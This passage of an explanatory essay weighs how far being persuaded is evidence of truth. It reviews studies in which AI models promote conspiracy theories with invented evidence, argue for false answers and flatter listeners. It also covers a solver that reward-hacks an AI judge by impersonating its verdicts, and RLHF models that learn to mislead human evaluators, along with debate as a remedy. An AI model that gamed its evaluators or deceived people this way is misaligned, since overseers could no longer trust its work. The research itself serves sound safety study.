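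A more limited claim is that an evaluator's acceptance is weak evidence if the producer could search freely, his drafts gave her fresh chances to make a mistake, and she had no way of checking the result. She doesn't have to rely on this claim sounding right, because she can confirm the figures for the search through ten versions with a calculator. Whether a particular producer's drafts gave her fresh chances is a factual question, and if they didn't, she can reject the debunker's verdict on that essay.

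### Rejecting an argument without finding the flaw

People often think an argument's conclusion is false but can't find a mistake in the argument. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Jeremy Fantl argues that they may sometimes refuse to be persuaded, because someone can know that a conclusion is false, and so know that the argument for it is misleading, even after spending time on it, finding each step compelling and failing to locate the mistake. For example, Zeno argued that a fast runner can never overtake a slow one, because by the time the fast runner reaches the point where the slow one was, the slow one has moved on. People knew that the conclusion was false long before anyone could say precisely where the argument failed.

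Fantl also argues that a lack of expertise can help a person keep such knowledge. Failing to find a flaw is strong evidence that an argument is sound only if the reader would probably have noticed a flaw had there been one. Suppose an argument has a 1 per cent chance of being sound, given everything known before anyone reads it. An expert who spots 90 per cent of flaws and finds none should raise that to about 9 per cent, but a layperson who spots 20 per cent and finds none should raise it only to about 1.2 per cent.

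The most serious objection is that people who are wrong can reason in the same way. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis showed that deaths in a Vienna maternity ward fell sharply once doctors disinfected their hands. Many of his colleagues were sure he was wrong about the cause. Fantl can answer that they did not *know* this, and that only knowledge entitles someone to dismiss the argument. But false certainty feels the same as knowledge, as it did to Anton and Bert. The objection is weaker if the person dismissing the argument can say where their confidence comes from and why that source is independent of the doubt. Anyone who has watched a race can do this for Zeno's runner, but the Viennese doctors would have had to appeal to the theory of disease that Semmelweis's figures called into question.

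The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a broader reluctance in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric reconstruction of ancient history and finding it convincing, then finding the critics convincing, then the replies to the critics. This stopped when he read other unorthodox historians, who were almost as persuasive and whose theories contradicted one another. He decided that convincing arguments in this field were no evidence for him, and that he should keep his original opinion, which was to trust the professional archaeologists. The contradictions let him test his own judgment without knowing which theory, if any, was true. A reader who finds each of five mutually exclusive theories convincing on its own has been wrong at least four times.

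One objection to Alexander's policy is that it preserves whatever a person believed first. A reader who grew up with Velikovsky's books would keep believing them. Deferring to experts avoids this only if she has good reason to think they are reliable. Experts also could not correct their own mistakes if none of them ever accepted an unwelcome argument. Alexander partly meets the objection by limiting the policy. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and distrusts it mainly in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments.

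A person who declines to be convinced also doesn't have to call the argument unsound. An investor who finds nothing wrong with a prospectus can decline to invest without accusing the promoter of fraud. She has less excuse for holding back if she refuses to look at the company's public accounts when ten minutes with them would settle the matter.

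## Whether true conclusions are easier to argue for than false ones

When a producer searches for arguments that convince an evaluator, her being convinced can become weaker evidence if her likelihood ratio starts at 4, but not if it starts at 1, because then it was no evidence to begin with. Experimenters can measure this starting point by having equally able persuaders argue for true and false claims and comparing how often each side succeeds. The truth advantage is how much better the true side does. Training a persuader against the evaluator or adding an opponent could change this advantage, so the simplest case to start with is a single persuader who has not been trained on these listeners.

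### One person who has the answer

Peter is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Henry. Peter is married and Henry is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Henry, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Peter, who is married, is looking at her. Many people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

When the answer to a problem can be demonstrated in words or mathematics, anyone who has seen why it is correct can show someone who hasn't. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied groups working on such problems. One correct member with an argument often convinces the rest, as in the Wason selection task. Mercier calls this pattern "truth wins".

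Confidence alone does not explain this. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier) reports that many individuals switched to the correct answer to such problems when given arguments against their own. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier) found that a surprising right answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. Most people underestimate how much discussion helps, and the six studies in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (Mercier, Trouche and colleagues) found that even specialists do.

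The first condition of the third-factor reply is that the evaluator accepts arguments for true claims more often than arguments for false ones. People seem to meet this condition when a group works on a puzzle whose answer has a short demonstration. However, the person who solves the puzzle may simply be the group's best reasoner, in which case the two sides are not equally able. Nobody in the group has a reason to keep defending the wrong answer, either.

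### The same model on both sides

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) dealt with both problems by having the same AI model argue for either side. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated their belief in the theory between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 took part. The model then argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the other half, and in most of the studies it was allowed to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so when the model argued against a theory, it was nearly always defending the true conclusion.

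In the second study, 814 people talked to OpenAI's standard GPT-4o. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The one-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the confidence interval rules out an average truth advantage of more than about 3.6 points. Participants in the first two studies also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them. (Over all four studies, a combined rating of strength, novelty, fairness and tone slightly favoured the arguments against.)

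Large shifts in belief were more common among people who heard the case against their theory, which the averages do not show. In the first study, 16 per cent of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. If only such large shifts counted as acceptance, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.3. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because participants started at 55 on average and so had more room to fall than to rise. Nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

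In the third study, the researchers told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief then rose by 4.6 points when the model was told to argue for a theory and fell by 11.0 when it was told to argue against one. One reason for the gap is that the model did not argue for the false side in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When it did promote the theory, its effect was about 64 per cent of what it had been in the second study. In a like-for-like comparison, arguing for the truth still had the larger effect, but by only about three points. These analyses were exploratory.

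A persuader who is not allowed to lie can still mislead by choosing which facts to mention, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. When the model was instructed to be accurate, only 6 per cent of its claims in support of conspiracy theories were clearly false, so fact-checkers would have found little to object to. The fault in such an argument is mainly in the step from its premises to its conclusion.

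The researchers' fourth study used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points and lowered it by 17, Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16 and lowered it by 25, and Grok 4 raised it by 21 and lowered it by 19. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was asked to raise it. GPT-5.2's users were better protected than Grok 4's because of how the model behaved, not because of their own judgement.

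After a model had argued for a theory, participants learned that it might have lied, and a second model rebutted its false claims. In the second study, this lowered belief by 15.4 points, to about three points below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after the first conversation, then fell to 10 per cent after the correction. In the fourth study, people who had heard the case against their theory also received the correction, and their belief stayed lower, so the correction didn't simply return everyone to where they began. But the second model was told to find falsehoods and supplied the rebuttals itself, so these results give little evidence about whether participants could have found the falsehoods on their own.

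These results count against the first condition, at least on average, for people who are unsure of a subject. They are also relevant to the fourth, that the persuader does not change the evaluator's standards. In the first study, trust in AI rose after the misleading conversations as well as the others, so people who had just heard false claims did not become more careful about the next ones.

People may be stricter about what they will repeat in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a theory lowered the proportion of participants who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for a theory raised it by no more than 9 points with any of the models. Since belief moved by similar amounts in both directions, the difference seems to come from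 what people are willing to vouch for. An evaluator who asked whether she would publicly endorse each argument's conclusion might therefore have a higher likelihood ratio than one who reports only what she thinks.

### When listeners resist false answers

If a man in a canoe on a swimming pool moves a rock from the canoe into the water, the pool's water level goes down. The rock displaces its own weight of water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. In a preliminary survey for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 19 per cent of students chose the right answer when asked what happens to the water level.

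In each of that paper's four experiments, participants answered thirty such questions and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser assigned to argue for a particular answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. Each question had two possible answers, so when the adviser disagreed with the participant, one of them was right.

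In final conversations, where the AI models always disagreed with the participant, they succeeded almost as often with false answers as with true ones. When they disagreed with the participant in first conversations, they succeeded 82 per cent of the time with true answers and 60 per cent with false ones. The gap was probably smaller in final conversations because, in the first two experiments, the researchers chose a question for them that the participant was very unsure about. In the combined data, the advantage of true answers grew with the participant's initial confidence.

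The table shows success rates among people who disagreed with the adviser. As in earlier examples, the last column assumes that one claim in ten is true.

| Adviser and listener | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Likelihood ratio | Probability that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, listener 50% confident (estimate) | 83% | 82% | 1.0 | 10% |
| AI, listener 90% confident (estimate) | 77% | 60% | 1.3 | 12% |
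| AI in conversation, confident listeners, no feedback | 81% | 48% | 1.7 | 16% |
| AI giving a bare hint, confident listeners, no feedback | 25% | 32% | 0.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5, confident listeners | 78% | 63% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Another participant, confident listeners | 65% | 33% | 2.0 | 18% |

All these ratios are well below 4. The graders of school mathematics in Sun and colleagues' experiment reached 4.2, but they could check the steps of written solutions.

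Confidence made people harder to talk out of their initial answer, but mainly when that answer was right. As confidence rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the estimated chance of being talked out of a right answer fell from 82 to 60 per cent, while the chance of being talked out of a wrong one fell from 83 to 77 per cent. If confidence merely made people stubborn, it should have had the same effect on both groups. The people who were right probably knew something that conflicted with the false argument, as we would expect if the third-factor reply is correct.

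But the people who were unsure, and so most needed an argument, were about as likely to accept a false answer as a true one. Listeners also can't tell from their own confidence whether they know the answer, because 45 per cent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

The bare hint was a single line from the adviser saying that a certain answer was correct. It persuaded people less often than a conversation did, and it was no more persuasive when the answer was true than when it was false. This fits Claidière and colleagues' finding that a surprising right answer needs discussion to spread. In a conversation, a listener can ask questions, and a false answer may lead to contradictions.

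Some of the advantage may come from the persuaders. Human advisers defending a false answer succeeded 43 per cent of the time if they had initially chosen that answer, but only 26 per cent if they had chosen the right one. Those who had chosen the right answer may have found it hard to argue for something they thought was false. An AI model instructed to deceive may not have this difficulty, and GPT-5's advantage when defending true answers was too small to be sure of. However, the researchers could not show that the advantage was larger for humans than for AI. They also note that an AI model would usually have given the true answer anyway, so any advantage it has may come from defending its own opinion rather than from defending the truth.

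### How many false claims an able persuader can defend

One of the questions is about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. On which day is it half as big as it will be on day ten? The right answer is day nine. When the AI model had to argue for day five, it gave up in 54 per cent of the conversations. On 11 of the 30 questions, no model ever gave up.

This matters for the reply's second condition, that few false claims have an argument the evaluator would accept. A producer who can keep trying will get at least as many false claims accepted as one who gets a single attempt, so the success rate of single attempts is a minimum. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 82 per cent of unsure participants accepted false answers at the first attempt. Even if every true claim has some argument that would convince such people,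 their likelihood ratio after an unlimited search could be at most 1/0.82, or about 1.2.

That figure exaggerates the power of the arguments, since unsure people often change their answers anyway. The researchers estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. The third experiment avoids this problem because its final question was one that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. Only about 3 per cent would have switched by chance, but without feedback the model talked 44 per cent of them out of the right answer. For these participants, the ratio after an unlimited search could be at most about 2.3.

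These limits apply to two-choice questions chosen because many people get them wrong. An evaluator would do better on a subject full of claims like "day five."

### What people learn from feedback

The third experiment also tested whether participants learn to distrust a bad adviser. Over the first four conversations, some participants had an AI adviser that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. Half of the participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, every adviser argued for a false answer, so "helpful" and "unhelpful" describe only an adviser's record in the first four.

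| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answers | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Participants got no feedback | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

The adviser's record made a large difference when there was feedback. Without feedback, the adviser that had been wrong four times did ten points better than the one that had been right, though that gap could be due to chance.

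Feedback protected people from the adviser that had misled them, but it left them more exposed to the one with a perfect record. The advisers' final answer was always false, so the 67 per cent who followed an adviser with a perfect record gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. They had learned how far to trust a source, which is different from learning to tell a good argument from a bad one. A dishonest persuader could exploit this trust by deliberately giving four correct answers before a false one.

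This bears on the third condition, that the evaluator's good record holds for selected arguments as well as ordinary ones. The participants faced a change like the one from ordinary to selected arguments when trust they had formed in one set of conversations misled them in the next, although nobody in the experiment selected arguments from a long list of drafts. An evaluator might learn more from feedback on her own verdicts about a mixture of true and false claims from the same source.

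Participants without feedback noticed some of the falsehoods. They accepted false answers less often than true ones in the first four conversations, but this did not make them more sceptical of the unhelpful adviser in the fifth. Even people who recognized that an adviser was unreliable often followed its advice. In the first experiment, participants with feedback rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet it still persuaded 61 per cent of them in the final conversation.

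### Bad arguments for true answers

All of these success rates classify arguments by whether their conclusions are true, so they count some bad arguments as successes for the truth. In one conversation, a human adviser defended the correct answer with mistaken reasoning, and the participant accepted it.

Such cases may be common. When human advisers had to argue for a true answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, claiming, for example, that helium lets a balloon defy gravity or that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. AI advisers did so in about 5 per cent, mostly by getting a detail wrong in an otherwise correct argument.

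Suppose human advisers argue for 100 true and 100 false answers. At the rates in the fourth experiment, 98 of these arguments succeed, and 65 of the 98 (66 per cent) have true conclusions. If false statements don't affect whether an argument succeeds, about 42 of those 65 contain no false statements. So about 43 per cent of the successful arguments have a true conclusion and no false statements. The share that are sound could be higher, because an argument doesn't always depend on its false details, or lower, because true statements can be put together badly.

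An AI adviser that flattered the participant was also more likely to persuade them, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the persuasion. If it did, flattery made the adviser's arguments more convincing without making them sounder.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that listeners respond mainly to the quality of evidence. It compares AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters. In three of its four studies, the persuaders tried to change people's attitudes on British policy questions. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the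 variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. When the researchers limited the AI models to messages of human length at human speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models lost their lead over debaters who had practised against them.

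Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary the number of claims independently of other factors, so their results don't show that more claims cause more persuasion. The policy questions also have no established correct answers, so the results concern the truth of the premises, not of the conclusions. But if listeners respond to the number of factual claims they hear and can't tell which are true, a persuader can make almost any false conclusion more convincing by adding more claims, which would count against the second condition.

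### How careful the listeners were

Few of the people in the experiments with AI models had everything a careful evaluator needs: time, relevant knowledge and the willingness to look for flaws.

Participants had little time and did not always use it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, conversations could last five minutes, but those in the first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes. In the second conspiracy study, the typical conversation took under six minutes, and the model wrote about 1,250 words to the participant's 120 or so. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Looking up every claim, at three minutes each, would take nearly two hours.

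The researchers told participants answering reasoning questions not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. They also did not pay extra for correct answers. But they warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically, so the participants' failures were not due to a belief that the adviser was infallible.

The studies also favoured topics that participants knew little about. Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about their chosen theory, and students answered the reasoning questions correctly 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. These choices leave plenty of room for persuasion, but they make the results a poor guide to how experts would judge arguments in their own field.

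Some evidence also suggests that arguments change people's considered views less than their immediate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months later, the AI models' effect on policy attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points. Some people may have found the arguments weaker on reflection, though others may have forgotten them.

In the first three experiments with reasoning questions, people who described themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, while people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Neither result shows that more knowledgeable or more thoughtful people have a larger truth advantage, because someone can be harder to persuade without being better at telling true answers from false ones. If someone becomes half as likely to accept every argument, good or bad, their likelihood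 ratio stays the same.

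## Whether the correlation survives training against the evaluator

If a persuader is rewarded each time he convinces a listener, he will do more of whatever worked, and the listener's likelihood ratio may fall below what it was before the persuader was trained. But a persuader who can choose his own answers can also convince more people by being right more often. The debunker's ten-version calculation excludes this possibility because it fixes the share of true claims at one in ten, however hard the producer works.

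Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is training one AI model with another model's verdicts as the reward. Reward hacking is earning the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

### Training a model to satisfy a weaker judge

The researchers at Google DeepMind used mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The solver was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. Working alone, the judge solved about 67 per cent of the problems. The solver started slightly below that but had more room to improve.

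1. The solver reads a problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution that ends in an answer.
2. The judge reads the problem and the written solution, and decides whether the answer is right. It never sees the answer key.
3. The judge does this eight times. The reward is the share of verdicts in the solver's favour, so six out of eight earn 0.75.
4. The training algorithm makes the solver more likely to write the kind of solution that earned a high reward, and the process repeats.

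The researchers used the answer key only to keep score. Being right could help the solver only by convincing the judge.

To see how well the verdicts matched the truth, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient. It combines the numbers of right answers the judge accepts (TP) and rejects (FN) with the numbers of wrong answers it accepts (FP) and rejects (TN):

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

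Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The correlation coefficient between being right and being accepted is (63 × 21 − 9 × 7) / √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28), or about 0.61. It would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate (a likelihood ratio of 1).

At first, training made the solver better at mathematics. Its accuracy on problems it had not practised peaked at 72.6 per cent, above the judge's 67 per cent. The third-factor reply predicts this result. The judge was competent enough that solving the problem was a good way to convince it, so the solver learned to solve problems that the judge could not.

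Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the correlation between verdicts and right answers declined steadily. The solver had learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, to write in an authoritative tone, to skip steps and to declare problems flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90 per cent of cases by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Nobody had altered the judge, but the solutions led it to check less. The third-factor reply's fourth condition, that the persuader does not change the evaluator's standards, therefore failed.

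None of these tricks depends on a particular problem. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap in reward between practice problems and new ones was much smaller when the judge supplied the reward than when the answer key did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. This counts against the second condition, that few false claims have an argument the evaluator would accept, because a trick that works on every problem supplies such an argument for every wrong answer.

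In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Early in training it complied, at one point writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but the reward soon overrode the instruction and accuracy climbed to a similar peak. Kenton and colleagues think that the solver found it easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. If so, true answers had an advantage with this evaluator until the solver discovered the tricks.

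### Training a critic as well

In the debate version, a critic reads the solution and writes a short attack on it before the judge decides. The critic's reward is one minus the solver's, so if the solver gets 0.75, the critic gets 0.25. A single model trains in both roles at once.

With a critic, the correlation lasted much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and then stayed roughly level. When the researchers used the true answers as the reward, accuracy peaked at 77.3 per cent, so adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers.

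The two-point gain is less certain than these figures suggest. It comes from three training runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates the certainty of their results. They put more weight on the stability of accuracy during training, since a developer with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and may train for far too long. But the debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate and spent half of each batch training the critic, so slower learning may explain some of the delay before accuracy declined.

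The critic was also a persuader. Its instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the solver losing. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems.

When critiques had no length limit, they grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's summary of the research for a wider audience, reports that accuracy then collapsed. The successful runs limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but such a limit also stops the critic from explaining an error that needs 300. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

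Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with worse results for the judge. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the problems in that experiment were easier and that the model could already solve most of them. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by restricting its reasoning.

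The solver's answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse. A judge who rejects nearly everything can still accept right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, and the solver can learn from that difference. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so they can tolerate a critic who lies, but a reader who relies on the verdict can't.

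The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but this did not make it good at convincing the judge. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent.

All these figures measure the accuracy of final answers. The researchers told the judge to ignore the quality of the reasoning, and the solver kept taking shortcuts even with a critic. The figures therefore give only an upper limit on how many solutions were sound.

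### More persuasive and less accurate

The effect of optimization on premises is easier to see in political persuasion, where fact-checkers can examine each claim even when people disagree about the conclusion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models and rated the statement again, and the researchers compared the results with a control group's. The conversations covered 707 issues and contained 466,769 checkable claims. An AI system with web search rated the claims for accuracy, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

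One method closely resembles the debunker's search. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most persuasive of 12 or more replies (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
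| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Training the model to imitate successful conversations | no clear effect | +4.9 points |
| Telling one model to fabricate information | no clear effect | −2.5 points |

The most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence. On average it moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. But only 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

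The last row of the table suggests that falsehoods were a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Persuasive models made more claims, and a larger share of them were wrong. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most effective methods would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and that the inaccurate share would rise from 16 to 30 per cent. That is about 16 accurate claims instead of 5, and about 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1.

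The methods that made these persuader models more convincing usually made their premises less reliable, though these results do not show that the models' conclusions were false.

### Results from 2024 and 2025

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had already found a similar separation with human evaluators. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would have taken too long with people giving the feedback directly, so they used automatic rewards that imitated human approval. For questions about a long passage, they tried one reward based on earlier evaluations of such answers and a general one based on people's preferences between chatbots. For computer programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few such tests.

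People then checked the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program. The correctness of the work barely changed after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
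| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | rose by 18.3 points |

After training with the specific reward, evaluators approved 65 per cent of wrong answers, more than the half they would have approved by tossing a coin. Even if they had approved every right answer, their likelihood ratio would have been only about 1.5.

Although nobody had asked the models to deceive, they learned to back wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtle fallacies. Their programs became harder to read, contained fewer of the common errors people look for, and could pass every test an evaluator wrote while still being wrong. As with the charity that tests its appeals, training favored whatever evaluators failed to check, even though nobody was looking for those gaps.

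*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer before a judge. The advisers had read a science fiction story and the judge had not. The researchers made the advisers more persuasive without training them, by generating several arguments and choosing the one that another model preferred.

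In consultancy, longer searches helped wrong advisers more than right ones, and the AI judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models argued well for correct answers from the start, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for wrong ones. In debate, greater persuasiveness helped the correct side more, and the judge's accuracy rose. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time in debates, 78 per cent in consultancies and 60 per cent without advice.

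The human judges saw arguments chosen as the best of 16 drafts, so those figures do not show how people's accuracy changes with more drafts. A tool also verified the debaters' quotations from the story. AI judges did worse without quotations, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily.

Selecting among drafts does not change the model. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first significant improvement, which came from training a model to debate against itself. Kenton and colleagues note that these debaters had to defend an incorrect answer half the time. The experiment therefore tested whether training debaters helps a judge choose between two given answers. Kenton and colleagues instead tested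 whether a solver that chooses its own answers gets more of them right.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* compared persuasion and truth as goals under the same debate rules. The 2025 experiment evolved written instructions for debaters over 20 generations, starting from 35 instructions in seven families, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. An instruction survived under the persuasion goal if debaters using it won, while pairs of instructions survived under the truth goal if they helped the judge find the correct answer.

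In 83 per cent of the conditions tested, the gap between results on practice questions and new ones was smaller with the persuasion goal than with the truth goal, by up to 13.9 percentage points. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better answers. A method that scores 68 per cent on both sets of questions has a smaller gap than one that scores 80 on practice questions and 70 on new ones, but its results are worse. In the experiment, though, the persuasion goal often matched or beat the truth goal on new questions. This may be partly because training for persuasion never used the answer key, and so could not overfit to it.

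The experiment was also small. Some conditions had only three practice questions and three new ones, so a single answer changed a score by 33 points. All the models came from one family. In one run that the paper describes in detail, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The paper warns against using persuasion as the only goal, because doing so can reward deception.

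### Where persuasion and truth separate

A solver that chooses its own answers can earn more reward by giving more right answers or by getting more wrong ones accepted. The table below uses invented numbers to show how a training run might shift from one to the other. The first row repeats the example of the judge with a correlation of 0.61.

| Stage | Answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Accepted answers that are right |
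|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 88% |
| Peak accuracy | 78% | 93% | 45% | 2.1 | 88% |
| Late | 65% | 98% | 90% | 1.1 | 67% |

The judge accepts 72 per cent of answers at the start, 82 per cent at the peak and 95 per cent late in training, so the reward rises throughout. The correlation falls from 0.61 to 0.52 and then to 0.18. Between the first two stages, the likelihood ratio drops, as the debunker expects, but an accepted answer is as likely to be right as before because the solver has become better at mathematics. Late in training, the ratio has fallen so far that an accepted answer is less likely to be right.

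The table may also explain why accuracy falls instead of just levelling off. At the start, the judge accepts right answers 60 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so turning a wrong answer into a right one adds an average of 0.6 acceptances. Late in training, the same improvement adds only 0.08. Each trick that gets wrong answers accepted reduces what the solver gains by being right, and training then does little to preserve its mathematical skill. A useful critic maintains the gap between the two acceptance rates, which a critic who gets everything rejected would eliminate by lowering both to zero.

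On this simple model, the turning point comes when the solver can gain more by exploiting the judge than by learning more mathematics. Anything that makes exploitation easier should make that point come sooner. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, and reward hacking began earlier. With this weaker judge, letting the solver answer the critic raised accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge with a critic. Training on a fifth of the problems also sped up the decline. Hacking was also faster when the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, because its choices depended on things other than correctness.

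Whether a judge's preferences remain a useful guide to the truth under selection also depends on the task. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment varied the amount of selection directly by choosing the solution a weak judge liked best from as many as 20. On programming problems, more selection increased the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. On the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test, it raised accuracy by 20 points.

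Adding a critic reduced the damage on the programming problems, but choosing the critic's most effective attacks made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found that critics they did not train were no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions and suggests that its searches may have been too short for a better critic to matter, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

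Kenton and colleagues say they cannot fully explain when reward hacking sets in. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose that strong optimization will exploit flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it. If they are right, a better judge delays reward hacking but does not prevent it. A proof checker without bugs would be an exception.

### What a fixed judge leaves unknown about careful people

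The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment could not learn, so seeing many fake verdicts did not make it better at spotting them. A person who kept finding fake verdicts written in her own voice at the end of solutions would probably notice, and might then reject every solution that contained one. She could also take longer over surprising answers, consult a colleague or ask how the producer had chosen the argument.

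People may also have weaknesses that a model judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues caution that their solver and judge had similar designs and training, and that a person supervising a far more capable system might fail in different ways. A tired reader may give in to flattery or to fear of looking foolish, and an experiment in which one model grades another's mathematics would not reveal those weaknesses.

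Wen and colleagues tested people and found that tricks learned against an automatic imitation of human approval also worked on them. But these evaluators had only three minutes per question, and each question was about a passage that most people need more than ten minutes to read. They were conscientious enough to earn bonuses for correct verdicts, but they lacked the time that a careful evaluator has by definition.

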